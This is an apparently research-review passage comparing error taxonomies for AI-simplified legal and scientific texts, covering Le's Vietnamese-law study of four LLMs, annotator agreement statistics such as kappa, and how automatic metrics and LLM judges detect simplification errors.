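The first part means that e₂ is a broader concept that includes e₁. Vendeville and colleagues also write that the change makes the simplified fact "contradict the source", which is a much stronger condition than the formula requires. For example, "The tenant may leave" does not follow from a rule about some tenants, but it does not contradict that rule either.

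The "not imply" condition fits the logic of broader and narrower terms described earlier, but some of the examples do not meet it. In one, a vaccine effective against measles in children becomes one that "prevents diseases". Measles is a disease, so on a literal reading the source implies the new sentence. The new sentence misleads because readers take it to mean diseases in general. *Overspecification* reverses the inclusion and keeps the "not imply" condition. It would miss the change from "written notice" to "a typed letter", because the tenancy rule implies the narrower version.

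*Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* (Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which programs had to detect the 14 types of error, and a sentence could have several. One training sentence describes a data protection law that specifies "legal and monetary penalties". The simplified version says only that the law "imposes penalties for violations", and its one label is overgeneralization. Here too, the simplified version follows from the source. The organizers, like the designers of the three-category scheme, warn that some of their "errors" may be acceptable.

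### Facts with an "unless"

A conditional rule does not divide naturally into subject, relation and object. The obvious fact to extract from the tenancy rule is (tenant, may end, lease early), which omits the condition. If S contains that fact, the source appears to give every tenant the right to leave early. Output A contains the same fact, so a comparison finds no error.

One remedy is to put the conditions into the subject, which becomes "a tenant who gave written notice of a serious defect more than 30 days ago, still has no repair and did not cause the defect". Output A's subject is then "a tenant whose landlord has not fixed a serious defect within 30 days". This subject is broader and the rule does not imply Output A, so the formula correctly classifies Output A as an overgeneralization. However, the first subject is more than twenty words long, and comparing two such subjects is as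 hard as comparing the original sentences, a task the facts were supposed to make easier.

Another remedy is to store the link as a separate fact, such as (the right to leave, does not apply if, the tenant caused the defect). Output A lacks this fact, so its error becomes a loss of informative content. The label for the same omission therefore depends on how the source is represented as facts. S would also still contain the unconditional right to leave, and Output A would still match it.

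*Linked propositions* are less prone to this problem. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023) splits a complex sentence into short propositions but records the relation between them, such as contrast, cause or result. It treats "except when" as one signal of contrast. TriQua, described earlier, similarly keeps qualifiers attached to the claims they limit. A comparison would then have to check the links as well as the propositions.

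Annotators can work without this notation by using the written guide that accompanies the formulas. The guide's definition of overgeneralization includes "omitting critical context, such as targets, qualifiers, or conditions" and turning conditional statements into absolutes. Output A is an overgeneralization by that definition. But the guide uses the same three examples for overgeneralization and loss of informative content. In one, the source reports that aspirin made heart attacks less likely among the over-50s but did not help younger patients, and the simplified text says "It reduces the risk of heart attack." The guide reserves loss of informative content for text that is uninformative rather than misleading, but this sentence could easily mislead a 30-year-old.

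The annotators labelled 2,659 sentences and found a loss of informative content in 19.6% and an overgeneralization in 11.5%. Given the shared examples, the difference between the two figures may reflect the annotators' habits as much as the models that wrote the sentences.

### Taxonomies for medicine and law

Specialist taxonomies divide errors more finely where a mistake could harm the reader. In *PERCS*, Salvi, Chawla and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to summarize 500 medical abstracts for four kinds of reader: laypeople, students preparing for medical school, researchers from other fields, and medical experts. Two physicians then used a list of 11 error types to mark and correct mistakes in the summaries.

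Three of the types concern added explanations: incorrect definitions, incorrect synonyms and incorrect background. "Painkillers" is an incorrect synonym for anti-inflammatory drugs, although many general taxonomies would allow it as a simpler word. *Jumping to conclusions* means overstating a result, as when "may help" becomes "proven cure". *Misinterpretation* covers changes such as replacing "FDA allowed" with "FDA approved". *Persona relevance* marks language that is wrong for the intended reader, so a sentence full of technical terms can be an error in the lay summary but correct in the expert one.

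The list groups several error types as "inference errors", but these include omissions and wrong numbers, such as 50 mg instead of 5 mg. "Jumping to conclusions" is closer to a wrong inference, though its example is a missing qualifier. A summary that gave a false reason for a correctly reported result would not clearly fit any of the types.

The rating guide in *JUDGEBERT* combines labels with a score. Five law students in Quebec compared sentences from French-language insurance contracts with versions by GPT-4 Turbo. They judged *legal meaning*, defined as how well a text conveys "the legal details and exceptions" without misrepresenting the law. Each student first chose a bracket on a ten-point scale (7–10 for accurate, 2–6 for imprecise, 1 for plainly wrong), then subtracted one point from the top of the bracket for each error, down to a minimum of 1. The four error types are hallucinations,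 omissions, confusions (mismatches with the source), and inconsistent use of terms.

Under this guide, Output A loses two points for omitting the written notice and the exception. A student who started in the top bracket would give it 10 − 2 = 8, and one who started in the middle bracket would give it 6 − 2 = 4. The bracket, chosen on first impression, changes the score by four points, while each error changes it by only one. Severity affects the score only through the choice of bracket, for which the student records no reason.

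The label for inconsistent terms also does not cover a wrong term used consistently. In Quebec law, according to *JUDGEBERT*, a "vehicle" can be moved by human force but an "automobile" cannot, so a bicycle is only a vehicle. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout is explicitly not a consistency error, even though it could extend a clause to bicycles. An annotator would have to record the change as a confusion instead. The students also saw each sentence without the rest of the contract, so they could not tell whether an exception elsewhere changed its meaning.

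Le built a taxonomy of nine error types for simplified Vietnamese law: omission of core elements, omission of exceptions, hallucination, misinterpretation, oversimplification, cross-reference failure, internal contradiction, irrelevant example and incorrect example. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026), on AI answers to legal questions, bases its checks for exceptions and completeness on Le's categories. It adds checks for procedure and for *modality*, the difference between words such as "may" and "must". A modality check might flag Output B, which turns a rule about what tenants may do into a duty for landlords.

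### Which failures have a label

The table shows whether each taxonomy has a label for each of the three main kinds of reasoning failure. "Partly" means that annotators can record the failure, but only under a label that also covers quite different errors.

| Taxonomy | Distorted condition | Wrong inference | Misapplied principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* | Partly: deletion, substitution | Partly: insertion | No |
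| SALSA | Partly: bad deletion, information rewrite | Partly: information rewrite, factual error | No |
| Wu and Arase | Partly: altered meaning | Partly: hallucination | No |
| Vendeville and colleagues | Yes: overgeneralization | Partly: factuality hallucination | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | Partly: omission, jumping to conclusions | Partly: jumping to conclusions | No |
| *JUDGEBERT* | Partly: omission | Partly: hallucination, confusion | No |
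| Le | Yes: omission of exceptions | Partly: hallucination | Yes: incorrect example |

Most of these schemes were designed for single sentences or summaries, where models rarely invent cases. That probably explains the last column better than oversight does.

The next table labels the three outputs from the tenancy rule using the three-category scheme and the 14-type taxonomy, to show what happens when no label quite fits. It also includes a correct version of Lan's story, in which the boiler wore out from age. The labels are illustrations, and trained annotators might choose differently.

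| Text | Three categories | Fourteen types |
|---|---|---|
| Output A: conditions missing | Deletion, 1 or 2 | Overgeneralization, loss of informative content |
| Output B: false "So" | Insertion, 1 or 2 | Factuality hallucination, out-of-scope generation or no error |
| Output C: Lan broke the boiler | Insertion, 1 or 2 | Contradiction, faithfulness hallucination or out-of-scope generation |
| Correct story: the boiler wore out | Insertion, 1 or 2 | Out-of-scope generation |

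Output A fits best. Both taxonomies can classify its error, but the 14-type guide supports two labels for it, and counting both would record one mistake twice.

The 14-type label for Output B depends on a law that the annotator may not know. If no statute obliges landlords to repair every defect within 30 days, the claim is false and the formula classifies it as a factuality hallucination. However, the written definition requires a conflict with general knowledge, and tenancy law is hardly general knowledge. If such a statute does exist, the claim is true and useful to tenants, so it counts as a clarification, not an error. The word "So" is wrong in either case, and neither taxonomy has a label for a false link between true statements.

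Output C could go into three of the four groups. An annotator who compares the last sentence with the restated exception may mark a contradiction, which counts as a fluency error. One who compares it with the source may choose faithfulness hallucination, even though the rule neither supports nor rules out Lan's right to leave. A third may mark the whole story as out of scope, because the guide includes additions that complete the source in that category. A study that reported totals by group would then split the same mistake across fluency, information and simplification.

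The correct story is a bigger problem because the set definitions require every important fact to be true. Lan does not exist, so the story counts as an out-of-scope generation, as would any invented example. The three-category scheme also records both the correct and the incorrect story as insertions. Neither taxonomy separates a useful example from one that could cost a tenant months of rent.

The label "Incorrect example" does separate them, as long as the annotator can work out the right legal result. But an editor still has to find out whether the writer overlooked the exception, miscounted the days or forgot the written notice. Annotators could record which condition failed with little extra work, since they already have to check the conditions to decide that the example is wrong.

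## Accuracy scores against error counts in simplified Vietnamese law

Le's study, published in April 2026, evaluated the same simplified legal texts with an accuracy score and a count of errors by type. The models ranked very differently on the two measures.

The study covers 60 articles from three Vietnamese laws, which Le chose for their complexity. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-1 each explained every article in simple terms and added a practical example. Each model did this twice, producing 120 texts per model and 480 in all. Five senior law students rated the accuracy of the texts on a scale from 1 to 5 and labelled the errors. They agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.72.

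The models were old by the time the paper appeared. xAI dates Grok-1 to November 2023, and the other three are from the first half of 2024. Google Cloud lists September 2025 as the retirement date for a late version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

### Nine types of error

The table applies Le's nine types to the tenancy rule. The illustrations do not come from the study.

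| Error type | How it might look in a text about the tenancy rule |
|---|---|
| Omission of core elements | The text never mentions the 30 days. |
| Omission of exceptions | The text leaves out "unless the tenant caused the defect". |
| Hallucination | The text tells tenants to fill in a "Form 12", which does not exist. |
| Misinterpretation | The tenant's right to leave becomes a landlord's duty to repair every defect. |
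| Oversimplification | "You can leave if your landlord is slow with repairs." |
| Cross-reference failure | Another article defines "serious defect", and the text ignores it. |
| Internal contradiction | The explanation gives 30 days and the example gives 60. |
| Irrelevant example | Minh gives notice because he has found a cheaper flat. |
| Incorrect example | Lan ends her lease over a boiler that she broke herself. |

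Misinterpretations are hard to spot because the wrong reading often looks sensible. Le reports that Claude 3 Opus misread the phrase "urgent situations". Vietnamese criminal law has a similar term, "urgent circumstance", which can exempt a person from criminal responsibility. According to LawNet's *Cases of exemption from criminal responsibility in Vietnam*, it applies only where causing some damage is the only way to prevent greater damage. Simplifying this to "an emergency" would drop the requirement that there be no other option. Claude 3 Opus may have misread a different provision, but a reader could easily make the same mistake with this one.

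The next table shows how often the students used each label.

| Error type | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of core elements | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 | 80 |
| Omission of exceptions | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 85 |
| Hallucination | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 | 71 |
| Misinterpretation | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 | 98 |
| Oversimplification | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 73 |
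| Cross-reference failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal contradiction | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 20 |
| Irrelevant example | 4 | 13 | 18 | 22 | 57 |
| Incorrect example | 29 | 39 | 24 | 18 | 110 |
| **Total** | **168** | **196** | **141** | **89** | **594** |

Incorrect examples were the most common error, followed by misinterpretations. Hallucinations made up only 12% of errors. If each text contained one example, as prompted, about 23% of the examples had the wrong legal result.

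### Why the accuracy score stayed high

Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy score (4.71 out of 5) but also the most errors (196, or about 1.6 per text). Grok-1 had the fewest errors (about 0.7 per text) but ranked third on accuracy.

Part of the reason is the scoring rubric, in which the example counts for only 10% of the accuracy score. Suppose a text explains an article perfectly and then gives an example that deserves the lowest rating, 1:

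> accuracy = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

Output C, with its incorrect example about Lan, would get this score, which is only 0.11 below the average of the best model.

The other errors also lowered the score only slightly. Claude 3 Opus's average is 0.29 below a perfect score, or about 35 points over its 120 texts. If the students gave all 52 of its irrelevant or incorrect examples the lowest rating, those examples account for about 21 points. That leaves 14 points for the other 144 errors, or about 0.1 each. Even if the faulty examples didn't lower the score, the other errors would account for only about 0.24 points each. A single omitted exception would therefore barely change the average unless the students penalized it much more heavily than the other errors.

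But the low weight of the example can't explain why Claude 3 Opus outranked Grok-1. Without the two example types, Claude 3 Opus had 144 errors and Grok-1 had 49, so the gap is proportionally larger. The two models had similar numbers of omitted exceptions and hallucinations (42 for Claude 3 Opus and 49 for Grok-1), but Claude 3 Opus also had 102 errors of types that the students never recorded for Grok-1. For Grok-1 to score lower on accuracy, either its errors were much more serious on average or the students lowered its scores for faults that have no label. They may also have rated the texts partly on general impression, as the annotators in *Averaging Bias* seem to have done.

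*Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* found a similar conflict between two kinds of human judgment. Two graduate students with legal training judged four systems' answers to 27 questions. One system had the best ratings for completeness, factual grounding and legal correctness, but came last when the same annotators ranked the four answers against each other. The system that came first in that ranking had the worst ratings for grounding and correctness. The differences were small and the annotators agreed only modestly, so the complete reversal could be chance, but an overall preference is still not a safe substitute for separate ratings.

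### How far to trust the counts

The same students rated and labelled the texts, so the conflict in Le's results can't come from differences between two panels. But any error the students overlooked is missing from both measures, and Le acknowledges that law students may miss subtle errors that a practising lawyer would find.

The counts also weight every error equally, whether it is an irrelevant story or a missing exception. Le calls Grok-1 the safest of the four models, but it omitted exceptions 21 times and had the most hallucinations. The table shows how the ranking changes when errors are included.

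| Errors counted | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine types | 168 | 196 | 141 | 89 |
| Omitted exceptions, hallucinations and incorrect examples | 62 | 81 | 56 | 67 |
| The same three types and misinterpretations | 85 | 122 | 90 | 67 |
| Irrelevant and incorrect examples | 33 | 52 | 42 | 40 |

Claude 3 Opus has the most errors in every row. Grok-1 has the fewest in two rows, but the third fewest in the second row and the second fewest in the last. Le's data therefore support the claim that the model with the highest accuracy score made the most errors, but don't establish which model was safest.

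An error count can reflect severity by leaving out harmless errors. In *LexAgentHallu*, annotators record an omitted exception only if it determines the outcome. This works for a test question with one set of facts. But readers of a plain-language text have different circumstances, so nearly every exception determines the outcome for someone. An annotator would instead have to estimate how many readers an exception affects and how much they could lose.

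Le's labels also overlap. According to Le, GPT-4o oversimplified by removing necessary conditions, but an annotator could equally call a missing condition an omission. The students recorded 80 omissions of core elements, 85 omissions of exceptions and 73 oversimplifications, which together make 238 errors, or 40% of the total. Incorrect examples are the most common type, with 110 errors, partly because the taxonomy divides lost content among these three labels. Merging just the two omission labels would give 165 omissions.

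This weakens Le's conclusion that the main challenge is legal reasoning rather than summarization, although a dropped exception is also a reasoning failure. Invented facts don't become more important, since hallucinations would still be 12% of the errors.

Some of the zeros in the table are puzzling. The students found no cross-reference failures in 480 texts, though provisions that depend on each other are common in Vietnamese law, or at least in its labour law. In *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law*, 38% of the questions require citing three or more articles. Perhaps Le's 60 articles contained few references to others, or the models handled those references well. The students may also have recorded such failures as omissions. An annotator would have trouble noticing a failure without the article that the text should have taken into account.

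Grok-1 has no recorded errors in five of the nine error types. It omitted 21 exceptions but no core elements, and it wrote 18 incorrect examples but no misinterpretations. A text can state a rule correctly and still give a wrong example of it, so this pattern is possible. But the other three models each had at least 23 misinterpretations and 21 omissions of core elements, so the students may have labelled Grok-1's texts differently.

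Some of the gaps between models are small for a study of this size. If errors occurred independently, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o (28 errors) about one time in seven. Errors probably cluster, since a difficult article may cause several in one text and the same ones again in the second run, which makes the comparison even less certain. The gap between Grok-1 and the others is too large to dismiss as chance.

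### Explanations from the models' training

Le attributes each model's errors to how its developer trained it. Le argues that GPT-4o oversimplified because its safety training favours short, neutral answers, and that Claude 3 Opus misinterpreted the law because Anthropic's training rewards helpfulness, which encourages connections that a strict reading does not allow. Grok-1 was a "cautious complier" that followed the instruction without filtering its output, which Le attributes to looser alignment.

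The study did not test any of this. The four models differ in size, training data and many other respects, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one training method. Zahraei and colleagues had better grounds for attributing Tulu-3's increase in inverted claims to a training stage, because they compared the model before and after that stage. GPT-4o's oversimplifications could have a simpler cause, such as a tendency to write shorter answers.

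The account of Grok-1 is especially doubtful. According to its model card, xAI fine-tuned it with extensive feedback from people and earlier models, so it was not obviously less trained to follow instructions than the others. xAI also published a raw version in March 2024. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1*, that version was not tuned for dialogue or any other application, and The Decoder noted that it was probably less safety-oriented than comparable models. If Le used the raw version, looser alignment would be a fair description, but a model not trained to follow instructions would be unlikely to make the fewest errors. Le describes all four models as closed-source, which suggests that he used the tuned version.

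Le also expects better prompts to reduce the errors, since the study's prompt included no worked examples and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. That may be true for some models, but evidence from other studies is mixed. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked ChatGPT-4o to work step by step, it broadened scientific conclusions more often.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) suggests that better prompts fix missing or incorrect statutes more easily than faulty application of the law to the facts. Experts commented on 104 answers to the exam's writing task. They criticized how an answer applied the law to the facts in 36% of those written with a plain prompt, 31% of those written with sample answers in the prompt, and 28% of those where the prompt also supplied the correct statutes. Complaints about missing or incorrect statutes fell from 34%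 to 17% of answers once the models had the right ones. Each group contained only 32 to 36 answers, and the experts wrote free comments instead of using a fixed list of errors. But their comments are consistent with Le's finding that a model given the correct article may still apply it wrongly.

### What an automatic metric would have registered

The model rankings are of little use for choosing between current models. Kim and colleagues' tests of rule application suggest that the best models of late 2026 would write far fewer incorrect examples than these four did. But the rubric would still give the example a weight of 10%, so the score would hide the remaining errors just as much.

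The error counts also give a rough idea of what an automatic precision score could detect. Of the 594 errors, 332 (56%) are omissions or faulty examples, which a score based on separate claims can easily miss. Another 171 are misinterpretations and oversimplifications, and whether the metric catches these depends on how it splits the text and how strict its checker is. Only 91 are hallucinations or internal contradictions. A check against the source should find most of the hallucinations, and a text that contradicts itself must contain at least one claim that a consistent source doesn't support. These figures are only as reliable as the students' labels, but the metric would still miss many errors even if the labelling contained large mistakes.

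Researchers in legal simplification still rely on the older metrics. *Decode the Law*, which introduces a dataset for training and testing models on the task, measures their output with ROUGE, BERTScore, SARI and a hallucination detection score, none of which would reliably catch an incorrect example.

In *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law*, GPT-4o mini scored how well the retrieved legal passages supported each answer's claims. Answers that scored higher tended to get worse ratings for factual grounding from the two annotators (a rank correlation of −0.345, where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse). This may be because the automatic score compares an answer only with the passages the system found, so an answer that faithfully reports the wrong article can score well even though it is legally wrong.

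A score can reflect errors in applying the law if graders score the application itself. In the German exam cases, Nagl and colleagues found that answers that matched the facts to the law well usually reached the right result, and that one rarely occurred without the other. Their rubric rates this matching separately, whereas in Le's rubric an incorrect example can lower the accuracy score by at most 0.4 points. Le could have kept the same weights and capped the score of any text with an incorrect example, much as *AgenticFinBench* does for critical errors. With a cap of 3, for instance, Output C would fall from 4.6 to 3.

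Le recommends that legal professionals review the examples from every model and also check the interpretations of models that tend to infer too much. Reviewing examples makes sense because many were wrong, but the two types of example error account for only 167 of the 594 errors, and a reviewer who read only the examples would miss most of the rest. Checking an example properly requires first listing the article's conditions and exceptions, and the reviewer could use the same list to find exceptions that the explanation left out.

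## Whether people and machines can apply the taxonomies reliably

Error counts like Le's are useful only if different annotators apply the labels the same way. Otherwise, part of the difference between two models may come from who labelled which text. Researchers check this by having several people label the same texts and measuring how often they agree.

### How kappa corrects for chance

Suppose two annotators each read 100 simplified rules and mark the ones that have lost an exception. Each marks 50 rules, and 47 of these are the same. They also leave the same 47 rules unmarked, so they agree on 94 of the 100. But two people who each marked half of the rules at random would still agree on about 50. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

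> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.88.

Now suppose that lost exceptions are rare and each annotator marks only five of the 100 rules. Chance agreement is much higher, at 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, because two people who mark almost nothing will agree on most rules. The table shows how kappa depends on the number of rules that both annotators mark.

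| Rules marked by both | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.58 |

Kappa is an unreliable measure of agreement on a rare error type unless the sample is large. When two annotators check 100 rules and agree on 94, kappa is 0.88 if each marks 50 rules as having the error, but 0.37 if each marks only 5. One more shared mark would raise the first value by 0.04 and the second by about 0.2. If neither annotator ever uses a label, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

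For more than two annotators, researchers often use *Fleiss' kappa*, which compares the average agreement across all pairs of annotators with the agreement expected by chance for the whole group. By a common convention, values above 0.60 count as substantial agreement.

### Agreement on simplified science

For the 14-type taxonomy, Vendeville and colleagues collected 2,659 annotations of simplified sentences from scientific abstracts. The ten annotators included master's students in translation and technical writing. They marked at least one error in 69% of the sentences.

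To measure agreement, five of the annotators also labelled a separate set of 104 sentences, chosen to include every error type. The table shows their agreement on the four groups of errors and on the judgment that a sentence has no error. The last column is the average of the ten published Cohen's kappas, one for each pair of annotators.

| Label | Fleiss' kappa | All five agreed | Average kappa of the pairs |
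|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.38 | 67.3% | 0.38 |
| Alignment | 0.45 | 76.8% | 0.50 |
| Information | 0.02 | 47.3% | 0.20 |
| Simplification | 0.26 | 25.2% | 0.29 |
| No error | 0.34 | 38.9% | 0.41 |

Annotators agreed most on alignment errors, such as a stray formatting tag, which anyone can see without understanding the science. They agreed much less on information errors, such as contradicting the source, and on simplification errors, such as leaving out a condition.

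For information errors, all five annotators agreed on almost half of the sentences, yet Fleiss' kappa is only 0.02. Chance alone can produce that much agreement, since five people who each marked a random 14% of the sentences would all leave about 47% of them unmarked. The average kappa for pairs of annotators is 0.20, which is also poor, but in the other rows the two figures are close, so 0.02 may be too low. Fleiss' kappa can fall below the average if some annotators use a label much more freely than others, but an error in the published table is also possible.

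Some annotators also gave different answers to the same sentence. Vendeville and colleagues repeated eight sentences unchanged, and the five annotators were consistent on 100%, 100%, 78%, 78% and 56% of the repeats. With so few repeats, one changed answer moves an annotator's rate by more than ten percentage points. The researchers kept the least consistent annotator's labels to preserve the size of the dataset, and suggest that users who want higher quality leave them out.

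### Why the Vietnamese study reported 0.72

Le's law students reached a kappa of 0.72 using a list of nine error types. Two of the five students labelled each text independently, and Le calculated kappa before the students met as a group to settle their differences. The figure is therefore a fair measure of independent agreement, but several things could explain why it is so much higher.

The most obvious difference is expertise. Senior law students labelled explanations of law, whereas translation students labelled sentences about medicine, telecommunications and artificial intelligence. An annotator who doesn't understand the source can't easily tell a harmless rewording from a distortion. Le's students had also trained for the task and rated the accuracy of the same texts.

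Le measured agreement on all 480 texts, while Vendeville and colleagues chose sentences to balance the error types, which probably gave their annotators more borderline cases than an ordinary sample would.

The way kappa was calculated might also explain part of the gap. Le gives one kappa for the whole taxonomy and does not explain how the calculation handles a text with several errors. If this kappa measures only agreement on whether a text has an error, the comparable figure in the other study is 0.34, so most of the gap remains. If it pools the decisions on all nine types, it includes easy ones, since nobody used the label "cross-reference failure". But pooling would raise kappa only slightly, because students who labelled at random, with each type as frequent as in Le's results, would get about 0.04 instead of 0.

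Finally, agreement varies between pairs of annotators. In the study by Vendeville and colleagues, the pair that agreed best had a kappa of 0.73 on whether a sentence had an error, much like Le's students, but only 0.45 on simplification errors and 0.38 on information errors. Le doesn't report agreement for each error type, so it is unclear whether his students agreed equally well on incorrect examples and on, say, the line between omission and oversimplification. High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are right, because students with the same training can overlook the same errors.

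### How existing metrics did on the same sentences

Vendeville and colleagues then tested whether six existing metrics could distinguish sentences with errors from those without. FactCC did best, with an AUROC of 0.68. The question-based metrics FEQA and QAGS scored 0.52 and 0.51, about the same as chance. FactAcc, which extracts names and the relations between them, scored 0.44, and LENS, which was trained on human ratings of simplified sentences, scored 0.37.

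BERTScore had the lowest AUROC, 0.23. A value that far below 0.5 means that the metric separates the two groups fairly well but in the wrong direction, although the researchers interpreted it as limited ability. Sentences that closely resembled their source probably had fewer errors, while the calculation treated a high BERTScore as a sign of error. Reversing the direction would give 0.77, which is better than FactCC. BERTScore would still not be a good detector of reasoning failures, since it may just give higher scores to models that change very little.

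For individual error types, the researchers used AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw this curve, a program sorts the sentences from most to least suspicious and moves down the list. At each point, precision is the share of sentences so far that have the error, and recall is the share of all the errors found so far. A metric that sorts sentences at random has precision close to the error's overall frequency, so it scores about 0.20 on an error found in 20% of sentences and about 0.01 on one found in 1%. The table compares the best score for several error types with this baseline.

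| Error type | Share of sentences | Best AUPRC | Best metric | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of informative content | 19.6% | 0.225 | LENS | 1.2 |
| Out-of-scope generation | 15.7% | 0.249 | FactCC | 1.6 |
| Overgeneralization | 11.5% | 0.187 | LENS | 1.6 |
| Topic shift | 5.7% | 0.150 | FactCC | 2.6 |
| Prompt misalignment | 3.6% | 0.120 | FactCC | 3.3 |
| Factuality hallucination | 0.9% | 0.018 | FEQA | 2.0 |

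The metrics are barely better than chance at detecting lost content. If the baseline is ignored, they seem to detect it almost twice as well as prompt misalignment, which covers unrequested additions such as a new question. The types closest to a dropped condition, loss of informative content and overgeneralization, are among the hardest for these metrics to detect. The figure for factuality hallucination depends on only 23 sentences and could easily be luck.

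A high AUPRC can be just as uninformative. In the 2025 SimpleText competition at the CLEF evaluation conference, one task asked programs to find sentences with "spurious" content, and about 90% of the test sentences had that label. Vendeville and colleagues report that one entry flagged no sentences and was right 10% of the time, yet had an AUPRC of 0.90. The label was so common because the organizers counted a sentence as spurious if more than a tenth of its words or word parts could not be matched to the source, which would include a good deal of legitimate rewording.

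### Programs that label the error types

The test set for the competition's classification task, which used the 14-type taxonomy, was the 2,659 annotated sentences. For training, the organizers used algorithms and language models to insert errors of each type into error-free simplifications, which gave 42,392 sentences.

Marturi and Elwazzan (2025) had the best overall entry, described in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*. They trained DeBERTa, a language model suited to classification, on the artificial errors, and prompted the larger Llama 3.3 70B to flag errors by comparing each sentence with its source. A small neural network then combined the two sets of results. The table gives F1 scores for their entries and two others.

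| System | No error | Fluency | Alignment | Information | Simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa and Llama combined | 0.763 | 0.283 | 0.354 | 0.301 | 0.374 |
| Llama alone | 0.680 | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.269 | 0.306 |
| RoBERTa, a trained classifier | 0.694 | 0.233 | 0.249 | 0.114 | 0.128 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0.680 | 0.322 | 0.381 | 0.250 | 0.292 |
| BART, trained on the task | 0.404 | 0.270 | 0.472 | 0.078 | 0.128 |

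The prompted models did more than twice as well as RoBERTa on information and simplification errors. Those errors depend on meaning, and examples with inserted errors may not have resembled the mistakes real systems make.

The organizers conclude that programs can recognize error-free sentences but can't yet explain what is wrong with the others. The gap between these two abilities is probably smaller than the table suggests. Seven entries have a "no error" score of exactly 0.404. If that score averages F1 over both possible answers, a program that never called a sentence error-free would get about the same. In that case, the "no error" score of 0.763 should be compared with a baseline of 0.40, while the baseline in the other columns is 0.

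The AUPRC scores for the same entries give a clearer comparison. One simple classifier, which detected no errors in any of the four groups, had an AUPRC of 0.136 for simplification errors and 0.064 for information errors. The best entry had 0.224 and 0.156, so it had some ability to detect errors but was still unreliable. The simple classifier's scores also suggest that the published scores are averages over the individual error types, although the organizers describe a score for each group as a whole. Simplification errors of some type occur in 44% of the sentences, so the simple classifier would have an AUPRC of about 0.44 if that group were scored as a whole.

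The organizers offer three explanations for the low scores: the labels overlap and can be subtle even for people, the training errors were artificial, and some error types were rare. The first is especially important because the annotators disagreed. If two annotators often label the same sentence differently, a program that perfectly imitated one would still lose points against the other. Without the F1 that one annotator would get against another, there is no way to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the programs.

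Even the taxonomy's designers had trouble applying it. For the GPT-4o entry in *UBOnlp Report at the SimpleText lab of CLEF 2025*, Vendeville, Ermakova and colleagues (2025) put the full taxonomy and three worked examples into the prompt. In one example, "Bob went to the market. He loves fruit" becomes a sentence in which Bob "adores apples and wrote a poem about them". The answer given in the prompt lists a syntax error and out-of-scope generation but omits overspecification, although replacing fruit with apples is a clear case of it. In another example, "The cat chattered" becomes "The cat meowed". The answer calls this a syntax error, although the new sentence is grammatical and only its meaning has changed.

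### Newer models as judges of error types

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024. Newer judges tested in 2026 showed a similar weakness, though on other kinds of text.

For *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) collected summaries of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. Two annotators checked every summary for ten types of error, and the researchers settled any disagreements. Four models judged eight of those types, using a separate prompt with examples for each type. The table shows balanced accuracy for five types, where guessing gives 50%.

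| Error type | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a turn of the conversation | 82.9% | 60.3% | 64.3% | 54.8% |
| Puts turns in the wrong order | 78.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 54.4% |
| Attributes words to the wrong speaker | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
| Links the wrong items together | 68.8% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Changes the meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |

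Every judge was close to guessing on the "changed meaning" type, which includes exaggeration and turning a question into a statement, and so is the nearest of these types to a distorted condition. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerate changes of meaning more than the annotators did, since the annotators were asked to label fairly strictly. If so, the judges' poor results partly reflect a difference in standards. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, so today's best judges may do better.

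More detailed definitions helped only a little. When the judges had to decide whether a summary contained any hallucination, replacing a basic definition with the study's own list of types raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 65.4% to 68.4% and GPT-5's from 66.1% to 67.2%, but lowered Llama's from 64.4% to 61.0%.

Rare error types cause problems for judges as well as for kappa. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared models with people at marking errors in translations. The models matched human labels more closely on common errors, such as mistranslation, than on rare ones. People also found the task hard, and the overlap between the passages they marked had an F1 of at most 0.51. But on segments without errors, Qwen3.5-397B agreed with human annotators more than they agreed with each other.

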